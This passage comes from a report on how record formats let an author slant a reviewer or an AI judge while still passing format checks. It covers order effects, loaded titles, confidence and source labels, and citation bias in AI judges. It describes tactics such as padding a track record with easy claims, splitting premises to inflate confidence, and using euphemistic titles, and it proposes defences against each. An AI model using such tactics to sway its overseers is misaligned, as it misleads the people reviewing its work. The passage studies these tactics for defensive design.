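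A list is also hard to check because it may not assert any order of events. An author who groups entries by topic can truthfully say that the fix comes first only because it belongs under "engineering". The checker would have to predict whether readers will infer a sequence anyway, much as a logic-based fact-checker has to predict what readers will infer from a sound claim.

### How often AI judges change their answer

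Developers often ask an AI judge which of two answers is better. If the judge picks A when A comes first and B when B comes first, the order has decided the result. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) showed 1,850 pairs of answers to a range of judges in both orders. There were 1,500 ordinary comparisons and 350 hard ones about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. The table gives results for six of the judges and counts a failed response as a change of verdict.

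| Judge | Changed on ordinary pairs | Changed on hard pairs | Accuracy with one order | Accuracy with both averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.5% | 0.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 3.1% | 93.0% | 93.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.3% | 12.9% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6.1% | 9.7% | 90.7% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.5% | 24.6% | 89.1% | 89.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 8.7% | 28.3% | 84.3% | 84.9% |

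The strongest judges now almost never change their answers when the order is swapped, while cheaper ones still do on about a quarter of the hard pairs. Judges also differ in which position they favor, so an author who wanted to exploit the effect would need to know which model was judging. On the hard pairs, GPT-4.1 mini chose whichever answer came first 83 times and whichever came second 16 times, while Gemini 3 Flash chose the first 9 times and the second 77 times.

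The usual remedy is to run the judge on both orders and average its probabilities for the same answer. If a judge gives A 80% when A comes first and 40% when A comes second, the average is 60%. Averaging does little for accuracy. After correcting for the number of judges tested, Li and colleagues found a significant gain for only one, Gemini 3 Flash, which improved by 6.1 points on a subset of 270 hard pairs.

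Averaging the two orders does more to improve the judge's stated confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro was at least 90% confident in 40 of the 77 cases where it changed its answer when the order was swapped. If a judge is 95% sure of A in one order and 95% sure of B in the other, the average is 50%, so a person can see that the verdict needs another look. For Gemini, averaging raised the chance that a wrong verdict had lower confidence than a right one from 82% to 91%. GPT-6 Astra's confidence didn't improve, since it was never at least 90% confident when it changed its answer.

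Reordering the evidence inside one record, as a ledger experiment described in a later section did, is more complicated than swapping two answers. Twelve entries have 479,001,600 possible orders, so an evaluator can test only a sample of them. Testing more orders may not improve accuracy. Li and colleagues rotated four candidate answers through every position for JEV, a fast judge that returns only probabilities. JEV was right 72% of the time with one rotation and 70% with all four averaged. Reordering also won't reveal a preference for a particular identifier, such as "A", if the identifier stays with the position.

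### Position in an argument map

A list has one order, but a map's author makes several decisions about position. An argument can attach directly to the main claim or sit several links below it. Arguments under the same parent need an order from left to right or top to bottom. In many tools, the author or the software can also collapse a branch, so the reader sees only its heading until they click.

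Depth can change a computed score. In the earlier DF-QuAD example, one supporter raised the claim from 0.5 to 0.75, and an equally strong attacker brought it back to 0.5. Suppose the supporter is "trial users were satisfied" and the attacker is a crash report. If the author attaches the report to the supporter instead of the claim, it weakens the supporter from 0.5 to 0.25, and the claim falls only to

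0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625

Moving the report down one level has halved its effect. Sometimes this is right, because a fault in the user survey should weaken only the survey. But a crash that loses customers' data is a reason against release no matter how satisfied the trial users were, so it belongs at the top, although the format check accepts either position.

None of the experiments in this section varied the position of entries in a map, so we can only predict how position affects human readers. A reader will probably give more attention to the top level and may never reach an objection four links down. A collapsed branch should have much the same effect as the single node "possible technical risks" in the earlier example. The branch's evidence is still in the map, so the map would pass a check for omissions.

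A designer can reduce these opportunities by opening every branch to the same depth and showing how many arguments each closed branch contains. The software can also list every unanswered attack in one place, whatever its depth. This takes up screen space, and in a large map it may make serious objections hard to find among minor ones.

### Choosing an order

Shuffling the entries stops the author from choosing their order, provided that someone else's software does the shuffling and keeps a record of it. Otherwise the author can reshuffle until a favourable order comes up. Random order favours neither side on average, but each manager sees only one order. In the belief-adjustment model, a random order of the twelve entries would typically leave the manager about 18 points above or below the correct 50%. Shuffling each side's entries separately and then alternating between the sides reduces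 the error to about 10 points, but someone must first decide which side each entry supports.

If several people review the record, half can read it in one order and half in reverse, and averaging their conclusions deals with the remaining error. In the model, their errors cancel when the evidence is evenly balanced. This needs at least two reviewers, because one person who reads the record twice starts the second reading from their first conclusion. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an earlier study in which students acting as jurors gave a tentative verdict that affected their final one. An AI judge needs only a second call to cover both orders.

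Both methods destroy information when the sequence is evidence. If the manager sees "The error rate fell" and "The team installed a fix" in random order and without dates, she can't tell whether the fix came first and so could have caused the fall. Chronological order preserves this information and gives the author less control over the arrangement, but it can still slant the record. Teams tend to find faults early and fix them late, so a chronological record often ends with good news, which gets the most weight because the manager reads it last. The author may also be able to choose whether to date a fault by when it appeared, when a customer reported it or when an engineer confirmed it.

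Dating every entry, with a fixed rule for which date to use, solves more of the problem than any single order does. The software can then put events whose sequence matters on a timeline and alternate the remaining entries between the two sides. Someone still has to decide which events belong on the timeline, and an author who leaves the fall in the error rate off it can make the fix look effective again.

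## What can names and claim titles do?

Even if a record lists every relevant item and arranges the entries fairly, someone still has to give each entry a title. Readers take the title as a description of the entry, but a format check doesn't test what the title means, so it accepts both "N1" and "Minor issue".

### One map with two sets of names

The table shows part of a release map in two versions. In this schema, every link has a relation, either "supports" or "attacks", and a label that the reader sees on screen.

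| Part of the map | Neutral version | Loaded version | What the check tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title of first node | N1 | Minor issue | It is text |
| Description of first node | Users lose unsaved work if the connection drops | The same | It is text |
| Its relation to the main claim | attacks | attacks | It is a permitted word |
| Label on that link | L1 | raises a concern about | It is text |
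| Title of second node | N2 | Proven safeguard | It is text |
| Description of second node | The app saves a backup every ten minutes | The same | It is text |
| Its relation to the first node | attacks | attacks | It is a permitted word |
| Label on that link | L2 | refutes | It is text |

Both versions pass, but nothing in the map shows that the fault is minor or that anyone has proved the backup works. "Refutes" is also too strong, because a backup every ten minutes limits the loss but doesn't prevent it.

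Category names can bias how reviewers read a whole group of entries. An author could file the first node under "known limitations" or "data loss", and a busy manager may open it only if it is under "data loss". Names can also affect a computed score. The DF-QuAD formula doesn't use them, but a language model may read the titles before it sets the base scores.

### Renaming in code and proofs

Programmers can change a name everywhere it occurs and leave the rest of the program alone. This is called consistent renaming, or alpha-renaming. Take a function whose name suggests a safety check:

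```
def is_safe(release):
    return len(release.notes) > 0
```

A function named `is_safe` might test only whether a release has any notes. If a programmer renames it `f` throughout, the program usually behaves as before and passes the same tests, though there are exceptions, such as programs that look up functions by name while running. The test results are therefore no evidence that a particular name fits.

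Names can also mislead readers of formal proofs. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (Guu, 2026) gives a toy example for Lean, a widely used proof checker. A library defines `IsPrime(p)` to mean that p is prime and greater than 3. Lean then correctly accepts a proof that every such number leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6. A reader who takes `IsPrime` in its ordinary sense will wrongly believe that this holds for all primes, but 2 and 3 leave other remainders. A theorem's name can also mislead, for instance if a proof that a program eventually stops is called a "safety guarantee".

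Guu's theorem fits on a few lines, but it contains symbols such as `MonsterGroup`, whose definitions are in libraries too large to inspect quickly. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is much easier to check because it uses only positive integers, addition, equality and powers. *Lean Atlas* (2026) lists mismatched definitions among the main ways a formal statement can pass the checker without meaning what the mathematician intended.

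### Labels that change people's judgements

In psychology, attribute framing occurs when two equivalent descriptions of a feature lead to different judgements. *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information* (Levin and Gaeth, 1988) reports that consumers rated ground beef more favourably when it was labelled "75% lean" than when it was labelled "25% fat". Coglode, a website that summarises behavioural research, puts the sample at 96 people, half for each label.

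The gap shrank when people tasted the meat. Levin and Gaeth explain this with an averaging model, in which a judgement is a weighted average of a person's impressions. For illustration, say that the "lean" label alone leads to a rating of 8 out of 10, the "fat" label to 4, and the taste to 6. If label and taste count equally, the ratings become

(8 + 6) / 2 = 7 and (4 + 6) / 2 = 5

so tasting has halved the gap from 4 points to 2.

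*Framing Effects with Differential Impact* (Braun, Gaeth and Levin, 1997) later found a narrower effect. People tasted chocolate that came in realistic packaging labelled either "20% fat" or "80% fat-free". The label affected only women, who cared more about the fat content.

In a release record, "98% of tests passed" and "2% of tests failed" are likewise equivalent. A manager who opens the failed tests, like the consumer who tastes the beef, will probably be less influenced by the wording.

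Euphemisms give an author more freedom because they need not mean exactly the same as the terms they replace. *Controlling the narrative*, by Walker, Turpin and colleagues, reports four studies in which 1,906 US residents read short statements about what fictional people had done. Participants judged actions more favourably when the statement used the more agreeable of two terms. Kara-Yakoubian (2021), in *Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs*, gives the example of Emily, who works at either "a meat processing plant" or "a slaughterhouse".

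Participants also considered both kinds of statement largely truthful, and they trusted speakers who used them considerably more than they trusted liars. A manager who discovers an invented test result will probably distrust the whole record, but the title "Minor issue" is unlikely to provoke that reaction. In the fourth study, giving some participants factual details about the action reduced the effect of the wording but did not remove it. Participants knew nothing about the speaker's motives, so a manager who knows that the author wants the release approved may be more sceptical.

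*Euphemism as a powerful framing device that influences moral judgments* (2024) reports studies with 3,081 participants in which euphemisms for bribery and fraud made the offences seem less severe and people less inclined to punish them. The effect shrank but persisted when the researchers openly translated the euphemisms into plain terms.

Researchers at Ohio University ran five experiments that come closest to testing claim titles. They varied the name of a practice and kept its description the same. In the first, 293 people read an article titled either "Enhanced Interrogation of Terrorism Suspects" or "Torture of Terrorism Suspects". In all five, both liberals and conservatives responded more negatively to "torture". A claim's title may therefore sway readers even when a full description appears under it.

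One possible reason comes from a study of brain responses, *Euphemisms modulate the neural processing of norm violations*. Its results suggest that a euphemism mainly weakens a late stage of processing, when people reappraise an act they have already understood. But the title of *"Special needs" is an ineffective euphemism* gives an example of soft wording that does not work, so a designer cannot assume that every pleasant term will help the author's case.

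### When a name is worse than no name

In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, Avidan and Feitelson asked nine professional programmers to explain six functions from popular Java libraries. For each function, one group saw the original variable names. The other group first saw the variables named a, b, c and so on, and the researchers then restored the original names in two stages. Neither group saw the function's name.

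| What the code does | Original names | Letters first |
|---|---|---|
| Reverses part of a list | 2.5–8 minutes | 7–19 minutes |
| Finds the first of several pieces of text | 2–7 minutes | 12.5–22 minutes |
| Extracts text between two markers | 6–15 minutes | 15–18 minutes |
| Repeats a piece of text | 3.5–6.5 minutes | 5–11 minutes |
| Replaces several characters at once | 4.5–10 minutes, but 2 of 4 people were wrong | 8–12 minutes, all correct |
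| Shortens text by cutting out the middle | One person was wrong and one gave up | About the same time, all correct |

Good names clearly helped with the first three pieces of code. In the fifth, the names `searchChars` and `replaceChars` made people think that the code replaced one whole string with another. In the sixth, a variable held a number although its name suggested text. Avidan and Feitelson were not looking for bad names and noticed the problem only after the experiment had started.

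The sample is very small, and the people who started with letters eventually saw the real names, so their success doesn't show that letters are enough. Studying the code before any name could suggest an answer may have helped them. A record could likewise hide each title until the manager has read the description, although this experiment did not test records.

### How AI judges respond to names

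AI models can make the same mistake. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) replaced the original names in a piece of code with placeholders such as `var0`, or with names from an unrelated program. They then asked language models whether the code matched its own description or that of the unrelated program.

| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
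|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

Three of the four models scored almost as well with placeholders as with real names, but 20 to 25 points lower with misleading ones. These models are old, so the results are weak evidence of how much misleading names would affect today's best models. The effect also nearly disappeared when models had to identify the type of value a variable held, a task in which the surrounding code determined the answer. Renaming the variable changed accuracy by at most 3.2 points.

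Meaningless names seem to change verdicts mostly at random. In *Aletheia* (2026), models with 7 to 32 billion parameters judged which program was correct. When the researchers obscured the names in the correct program, 56% of the changed verdicts went to the wrong program, close to the 50% that random switching would produce.

Even "A" and "B" are not perfectly neutral. When an evaluator swaps two answers to test an AI judge, a text that was first and had the label A usually becomes second and gets the label B. If the verdict changes, either the position or the label could be responsible. To separate them, Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, tried all four combinations of position and label on 1,500 pairs of texts for each of three tasks. They tested Jev, the fast judge from the previous section, and two similar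 models, Clef Flash and Perplexity Decider. For a given text,

effect of label B = [P(B, first) + P(B, second) − P(A, first) − P(A, second)] / 2

where P is the probability that the model gives to that text with that label in that position. The effect of coming first is calculated the same way, with the two "first" terms positive and the two "second" terms negative. The table gives both effects in percentage points for two of the tasks.

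| Model and task | Effect of coming first | Effect of label B |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, humour | −2.3 | +3.9 |
| Jev, summaries | −6.1 | −0.5 |
| Clef Flash, humour | 0.0 | −8.6 |
| Clef Flash, summaries | 0.0 | +8.2 |
| Perplexity Decider, humour | +4.6 | −1.5 |
| Perplexity Decider, summaries | −0.4 | −1.4 |

Clef Flash was responding to the label, but a simple swap would make it look sensitive to position. It chose a summary 13.3 points more often when the label was B. Number labels affected its choices too: it favoured "2" over "1" by 7.5 points for summaries and "1" over "2" by 7.8 points for humour.

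The label's effect differed by at most 0.3 points between positions, so the label and position effects roughly add up. Averaging the two orders of a simple swap therefore cancels both. An evaluator needs all four combinations of label and position only to tell which effect is at work.

### Who should choose the names?

Neutral identifiers prevent the author from slanting a title, and any preference AI judges still have for one label can be averaged out. The drawback is mainly for human readers. In *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension*, 88 Java developers found faults in the meaning of code about 14% faster with descriptive names, though the names made no difference when they looked for syntax errors. In *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend*, Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt tested letters, abbreviations and whole words as names with 72 professional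 C# developers and also found that short names slowed people down. A manager with a map of fifty nodes called N1 to N50 would have to open them one by one to find the one about data loss.

A controlled vocabulary keeps meaningful names but limits authors to a list of defined terms. For example, an author could use "critical" only for faults that destroy data or lock users out. *AIProver* (2026), a system that turns mathematical research into Lean, similarly instructs its AI to look up the library's name for a property, read the definition, and use the name only if the definition matches the property in the original text. Someone would still have to check that each word in a release record fits its definition.

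Whoever writes the vocabulary also gains influence over every record that uses it. A list that offers "safeguard" but not "untested measure" favours release before anyone has looked at the evidence. The rating scale can matter too. When Agrawal and Mamidi replaced a five-level scale for the relevance of summaries with a three-level one, Jev's ratings rose by an average of 5.9 points out of 100 and Clef Flash's by 7.9. Jev's ranking of the summaries hardly changed, but if an organisation approved anything above 70, an item that had scored 65 on the old scale could now pass. The question matters as well. Clef Flash picked the same response as both the more helpful and the less helpful one in 68% of pairs.

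People who disagree about a subject may also disagree about which words are neutral. In *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers* (Walker, 2023), political partisans trusted speakers who used their own side's terms more than speakers who used non-partisan ones. Supporters and opponents of a release would do well to agree on the vocabulary before they see the evidence.

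The third option is for a second person or model to write titles from the descriptions without seeing the author's titles, since the bribery and fraud studies found that a euphemism still has some effect after translation. The new titles will often differ from the author's for innocent reasons. Avidan and Feitelson cite earlier research in which two people preferred the same term for a thing less than 20% of the time. Whoever compares the titles should therefore look for differences in meaning, such as "minor" against "data loss", and ignore differences that are only in wording.

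Guu recommends something similar for mathematics, where readers cannot check every definition themselves and have to rely on expert maintainers. This work takes a lot of effort and is never quite finished, because an update can change what a name refers to. Similarly, a title in a release record that was accurate on Monday needs to change if an engineer discovers on Tuesday that the dropped connection also damages saved files.

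## What do confidence labels and source labels add?

Even when titles are neutral, the author can still sway a reviewer through two small fields, the confidence label and the source label. A confidence label states how likely a claim is to be true, with a number such as 0.8 or a word such as "high". A source label states where an item came from, who wrote it or when. Reviewers need both, but a label can pass the format check and still be wrong.

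### Testing a set of confidence labels

Confidence labels are calibrated if they match how often the claims are true. For example, about 80% of the claims labelled 80% should be true. To test this, an evaluator collects many labelled claims, finds out which are true, and compares each confidence level with the percentage of claims at that level that are true.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, ran this test on open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked 100 problems it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and gave a probability for each. The researchers dropped 13 that were already solved or had faulty wording. The model attempted the other 87, and the proof checker Lean accepted its solutions to nine.

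| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

Every row shows overconfidence. The expected calibration error is about 51 percentage points. This is the average gap between the last two columns, weighted by the number of problems in each row. Predicting success at research is probably harder than judging whether a test log supports a claim, so the labels in a release record may be better calibrated than these.

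The bottom row shows why nobody can check one label alone. The model failed at its only 90% problem, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster also fails at one such problem in ten. Similarly, if a release record gives 80% confidence and the version turns out to be faulty, the label may still have been right. Even ten labels are weak evidence. If claims labelled 90% are true only 70% of the time, about 15% of ten-claim samples will still contain at least nine true claims. With a hundred labels, the difference between about 90 true claims and about 70 is hard to miss.

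### Calibrated labels can be useless

Suppose 60% of a team's versions are ready for release, and for every version the author gives the claim "this version is ready" a confidence label of 60%. The labels are calibrated, but they don't help the manager tell which versions are ready. They would help if true claims tended to get higher labels than false ones, which researchers call discrimination. A common measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher label than a randomly chosen false one, where 50% is no better than guessing.

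In the mathematics test this figure was 71%, so the labels helped rank the answers, although they were far too high. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 75% confidence, and only 5 of the other 70. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) illustrates the opposite failure, a well-calibrated signal that separates right answers from wrong ones poorly. To cut the error rate from 25% to 5%, a system using this signal would have to discard more than half of its correct answers.

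The Brier score covers both properties:

score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and lower scores are better. It also rewards honesty. If an author believes that a claim is 70% likely, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while stating 90% gives 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used this score to test 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them practically unanswerable. Guessing at random and always stating 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both with 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's more recent models in the test, did worst, with 0.367. Its labels fell almost entirely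 near 25% or between 80% and 100%, so a field that allows any whole number from 0 to 100 worked much like one that allows two words.

Other studies also find that models are usually too confident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports preregistered tests in which models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. Overconfidence is worse in small models, and *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. But Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on all four types of question in ConfidenceBench.

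### Five premises at 90%

Calibrated labels can still mislead a manager who has to combine them. Suppose the case for release rests on five premises: the tests cover the main functions, the backup works, the servers can carry the load, the update installs on every supported device, and no open fault destroys data. The author honestly gives each premise 90%. If they are independent, the probability that all five are true is

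0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59

so a conclusion that needs all five is only 59% likely. A manager who reads "high" five times in a row has no number to multiply and may well assume that the conclusion deserves "high" too. For the conclusion to reach 90%, each premise would need about 98%.

Verbal labels make the problem worse. If "high" covers everything from 75% to 99%, the probability of a conclusion that rests on five "high" premises could be anywhere from 24% to 95%. An author can exploit this by splitting one doubtful premise, with a probability of 59%, into five parts that can each be correctly labeled "high".

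Premises in a real record are rarely independent. If a conclusion needs five premises that are each 90% likely, it is 90% likely when the premises are either all true or all false, and 50% likely when no two can be false at once. It can never be more likely than its least likely premise, so software can flag a conclusion whose confidence label is higher than that of a premise it needs. This check requires the schema to record which premises the conclusion needs, and an author could evade it by presenting them as alternative reasons.

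### Why readers take confidence for accuracy

According to the confidence heuristic, people sound more confident when they know more, and confident people are more persuasive. Following the confident person is therefore often sensible. In *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) tested both parts of the heuristic with pairs of students who earned the most if both chose the right answer. In one experiment, 82 students had to judge which of two shapes was closer in size to a third. One member of each pair saw a clear comparison and the other saw an ambiguous one, and neither could see the other's. The member with the clear comparison was more confident and persuaded the other in 86% of trials, while the reverse happened in 8%.

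A third experiment found similar effects over instant messaging, so the heuristic can work even when people can't see or hear each other. The researchers varied the strength of the evidence rather than confidence itself, and the better-informed students also tended to suggest an answer first, so the experiments don't show how persuasive confidence alone would be.

The heuristic applies to people with common interests. Pulford and colleagues point out that a buyer is unlikely to believe a used-car dealer just because the dealer sounds sure. A manager may not know whether an AI system is more like a colleague or a dealer. Pulford and colleagues also cite earlier research which found that people usually assume confidence reflects accuracy until feedback shows otherwise.

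Showing confidence can also reduce trust. For *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a survey experiment with 4,927 Americans in which they coloured parts of AI-written search answers according to the model's confidence. Colouring only the uncertain passages lowered trust, and colouring both uncertain and confident passages lowered it by less. Li and Aral conclude that showing either high or low confidence reduces trust, but they never coloured confident passages alone, so the uncertain ones could account for the whole effect. If managers react the same way, they will trust an author who admits doubt somewhat less than one who leaves the confidence field empty.

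### What models know and what readers think they know

A language model's internal probabilities often contain information about its accuracy that its prose does not convey. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured this with 301 participants and three now-old models. Each model's confidence was the probability it assigned to its answer. Participants saw only the answer and an explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right.

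The models' internal confidence was higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one about 75% to 78% of the time. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in a correct answer than in a wrong one only 59% to 60% of the time. On multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated the models' accuracy.

In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and each step up raised participants' confidence. Longer explanations also raised it, but didn't help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses in which the phrase matched the model's internal confidence. In this simulation, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Participants still didn't answer more of the multiple-choice questions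 correctly, probably because they lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer. A manager who learns that a claim is doubtful, however, can at least ask for another test.

These results show that readers put the three phrases in the right order, but not whether they attach the right probability to any of them. Even organisations that define "likely" disagree on its meaning. The United Nations' climate panel uses it for a probability of at least 66%, while US intelligence analysts use it for 55% to 80%, so a reader who has neither definition has to guess. If a conclusion needs five independent premises that are each "likely" in the analysts' sense, the chance that all five are true is between 5% and 33%.

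### Numbers, track records and delayed labels

A numerical scale removes this ambiguity and lets software multiply the confidence values of premises and score the results. But it also makes the estimates look precise. A model that can distinguish only "fairly sure" from "guessing" can still write 0.83, and a manager may treat the second digit as meaningful.

Scoring confidence labels against outcomes shows how often claims at each level turn out to be true. The software could print the author's record next to each label, for example "14 of the last 25 claims at this level were true". People can also learn to correct for a miscalibrated system themselves. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged whether an AI's answers were right, using only its stated confidence. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten.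 With an AI that was more confident when it was wrong, their accuracy rose only from 42% to 69%, and 44% of participants never learned the pattern.

The task was unusually favourable because participants got feedback immediately after each of 50 trials, and the AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones so well that an ideal observer would have scored 97%. Release claims, by contrast, may take months to settle, and some are never settled.

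An author can also improve its track record by adding easy claims. Suppose it labels ten doubtful claims 90% and only five are true. If it adds forty trivially true claims with the same label, 45 of the 50 claims are true, and the set looks perfectly calibrated. The added claims also improve the average Brier score from 0.41 to 0.09. Someone other than the author should therefore choose which claims to score, and score the important ones separately.

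Another remedy is to hide the label until the reviewer has made a first judgement. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own, 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and 48.8% after they also saw its explanation. The explanation made participants more confident but not more accurate. All participants went through these steps in the same order, so the results can't show whether judging first is better than seeing everything at once.

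A first judgement probably reduces the author's influence. Pulford and colleagues avoided asking for one because they expected it to anchor the students and weaken persuasion. But a first judgement can also reduce the influence of good advice. Participants in the 2026 study knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, yet they were right far less often than that even after seeing its answer. Asking for a first judgement also takes time, so it makes most sense for claims that the reviewer can assess from the evidence.

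### Citations that sway AI judges

Source labels can change a verdict even when they add no information. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, gave AI judges pairs of answers with the same content, so the right verdict was a tie. One answer in each pair was plain, and the other had source titles, citation marks or blocks of quoted evidence. On 200 pairs about general knowledge, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Nearly all their other verdicts were ties.

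Further tests suggest that the source titles mattered most. GPT-5.5 preferred an answer with source titles alone in 58.8% of comparisons, but never preferred one with only the evidence text. Adding length without citations made an answer less likely to be preferred. Even when a plainly wrong answer had citations, the judges chose the correct one at least 93% of the time.

Telling the judge to ignore citations worked on the identical pairs, but Zhao and colleagues also tested pairs in which both answers were correct and the plain one gave a more complete chain of reasoning. The table shows how often each judge chose the better answer.

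| Instruction | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better answer | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Ignore citation formatting | 99% | 91% | 82.5% |
| Put correctness first, then support | 99% | 71.5% | 79% |
| Call a tie if both final answers are correct | 2% | 11% | 15% |
| Two steps: remove citations, then judge | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The drop in the second and third rows is more worrying than the drop under the fourth instruction, which practically tells the judge to overlook the difference. When given a reasonable warning about citations, two of the three judges called ties between some answers that really did differ in quality. The two-step method avoids this by first rewriting both answers in fixed fields without source names, but it costs 5.3 to 5.9 times as much as a single judgement. The first step also notes any missing support, so it may do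 part of the judging.

### Dates and authors

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) attached invented dates and authors to pairs of texts and asked two older models which text was better. Each figure in the table comes from 100 pairs and shows how often the model chose the first text.

| Judge and type of text | First dated 2025, second 1950 | First dated 1950, second 2025 |
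|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, explanations | 72% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, explanations | 58% | 42% |
| GPT-4o, stories | 77% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories | 77% | 73% |

Authorship labels had a similar effect. GPT-4o chose the first explanation 62% of the time when it was labeled as written by a human expert and the other as from an unknown source, and 44% of the time when the labels were swapped. Both judges also preferred explanations labeled "human" to those labeled "language model", though several of these differences were only a few points and could be chance. No judge mentioned a label in its reasons, so reading those reasons would not reveal the labels' influence.

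### Citations that people do not check

People trust chatbot answers more when they include citations, but seldom look at the sources. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 participants asked a chatbot their own questions and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Participants checked the citations of only 193 out of 1,976 answers, even though checking just meant hovering over a number to see a web address.

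Ding and colleagues report that even citations taken at random from other people's questions raised trust, but their evidence for this is thin. In their analysis, a citation raised trust by 0.39 points, and choosing it at random lowered trust by 0.27, which leaves a gain of about 0.13 that they did not test directly. When participants checked a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than an answer without citations.

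Li and Aral's much larger experiment gives stronger evidence. References raised trust in AI search answers just as much when they were broken or invented as when they were valid. The two studies' results on bad citations may differ because an address from someone else's question looks out of place, while an invented reference can look plausible. Either way, a manager who sees "build log 118" will probably trust the entry more without opening the log.

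A link to the exact passage makes checking quicker than a link to a long document. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) provides the nearest evidence, though it studied people answering questions together with AI and did not test links. Explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching between a person's answer and the AI's by 12%, whereas the AI's stated confidence did not predict switching well. Even an exact passage can mislead when the author takes it out of context. Someone also has to keep a fixed copy of every source so that the link still leads to the same words. Software can then confirm that the quoted words appear there, but not that they support the claim.

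### Labels that should stay

Removing every source label would stop these effects, but it would also remove useful evidence. Suppose one monitoring tool raises an alarm for 90% of faulty versions and 10% of sound ones, while another raises an alarm for 60% of faulty versions and 40% of sound ones. If a fault was 50% likely beforehand, an alarm from the first tool makes it 90% likely, and an alarm from the second makes it only 60% likely. If the record reads only "a monitoring tool raised an alarm", the manager can't tell which probability applies.

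A label is useful when it changes how much an item should count. The date of a test matters if the code has changed since then, and a tester's name matters if the tester also wrote the code. An origin label can also show a reviewer that three entries describe one test run. A date or a famous name adds little to a calculation that the reviewer can check line by line. Zhao and colleagues similarly say that a judge should ignore citations if only the final answer matters, but not if the task includes showing where the evidence came from.

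Software should fill in these fields when it can, rather than the author. A build system already logs when a test ran and on which version, and it can copy both into the record. For labels such as "expert review", which software can't fill in alone, someone has to decide who counts as an expert before the author needs one.

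## What passes through comments, notes and rationale fields?

Most formats keep at least one free-text field, such as the rationale in the release record, because software can copy a test's date from a build log but can't supply the author's reasons.

Designers keep these fields because they can't foresee everything an author will need to report. The open crash report may concern a device the company stopped supporting last year, an exception that no list of permitted values covers. A passed test may mean less than usual because the team ran it on an empty database. A manager who sees a confidence of 0.8 may want to know why it isn't 0.6.

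A schema can require the field to hold text, cap its length or restrict its characters, but none of these rules deals with meaning. Suppose the release record allows 200 characters of rationale, and the author changes nothing else:

```
before   "The full test suite passed. One crash report
          (issue 4021) is still open."

after    "The full test suite passed. Only one crash report
          (issue 4021) is still open, and the release is in
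          excellent shape."
```

Both versions pass the format check. The facts are the same, but "only" makes one crash report sound like a small number, and "excellent shape" restates the conclusion as if it were further evidence. To reject the second version, the check would need information about how many open crash reports are normal and how serious this one is.

### What machines skip and readers see

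| Free text | What the machine does with it | What the reader gets from it |
|---|---|---|
| Summary or rationale | Checks that it is text of a permitted length | The author's view of what the entries add up to |
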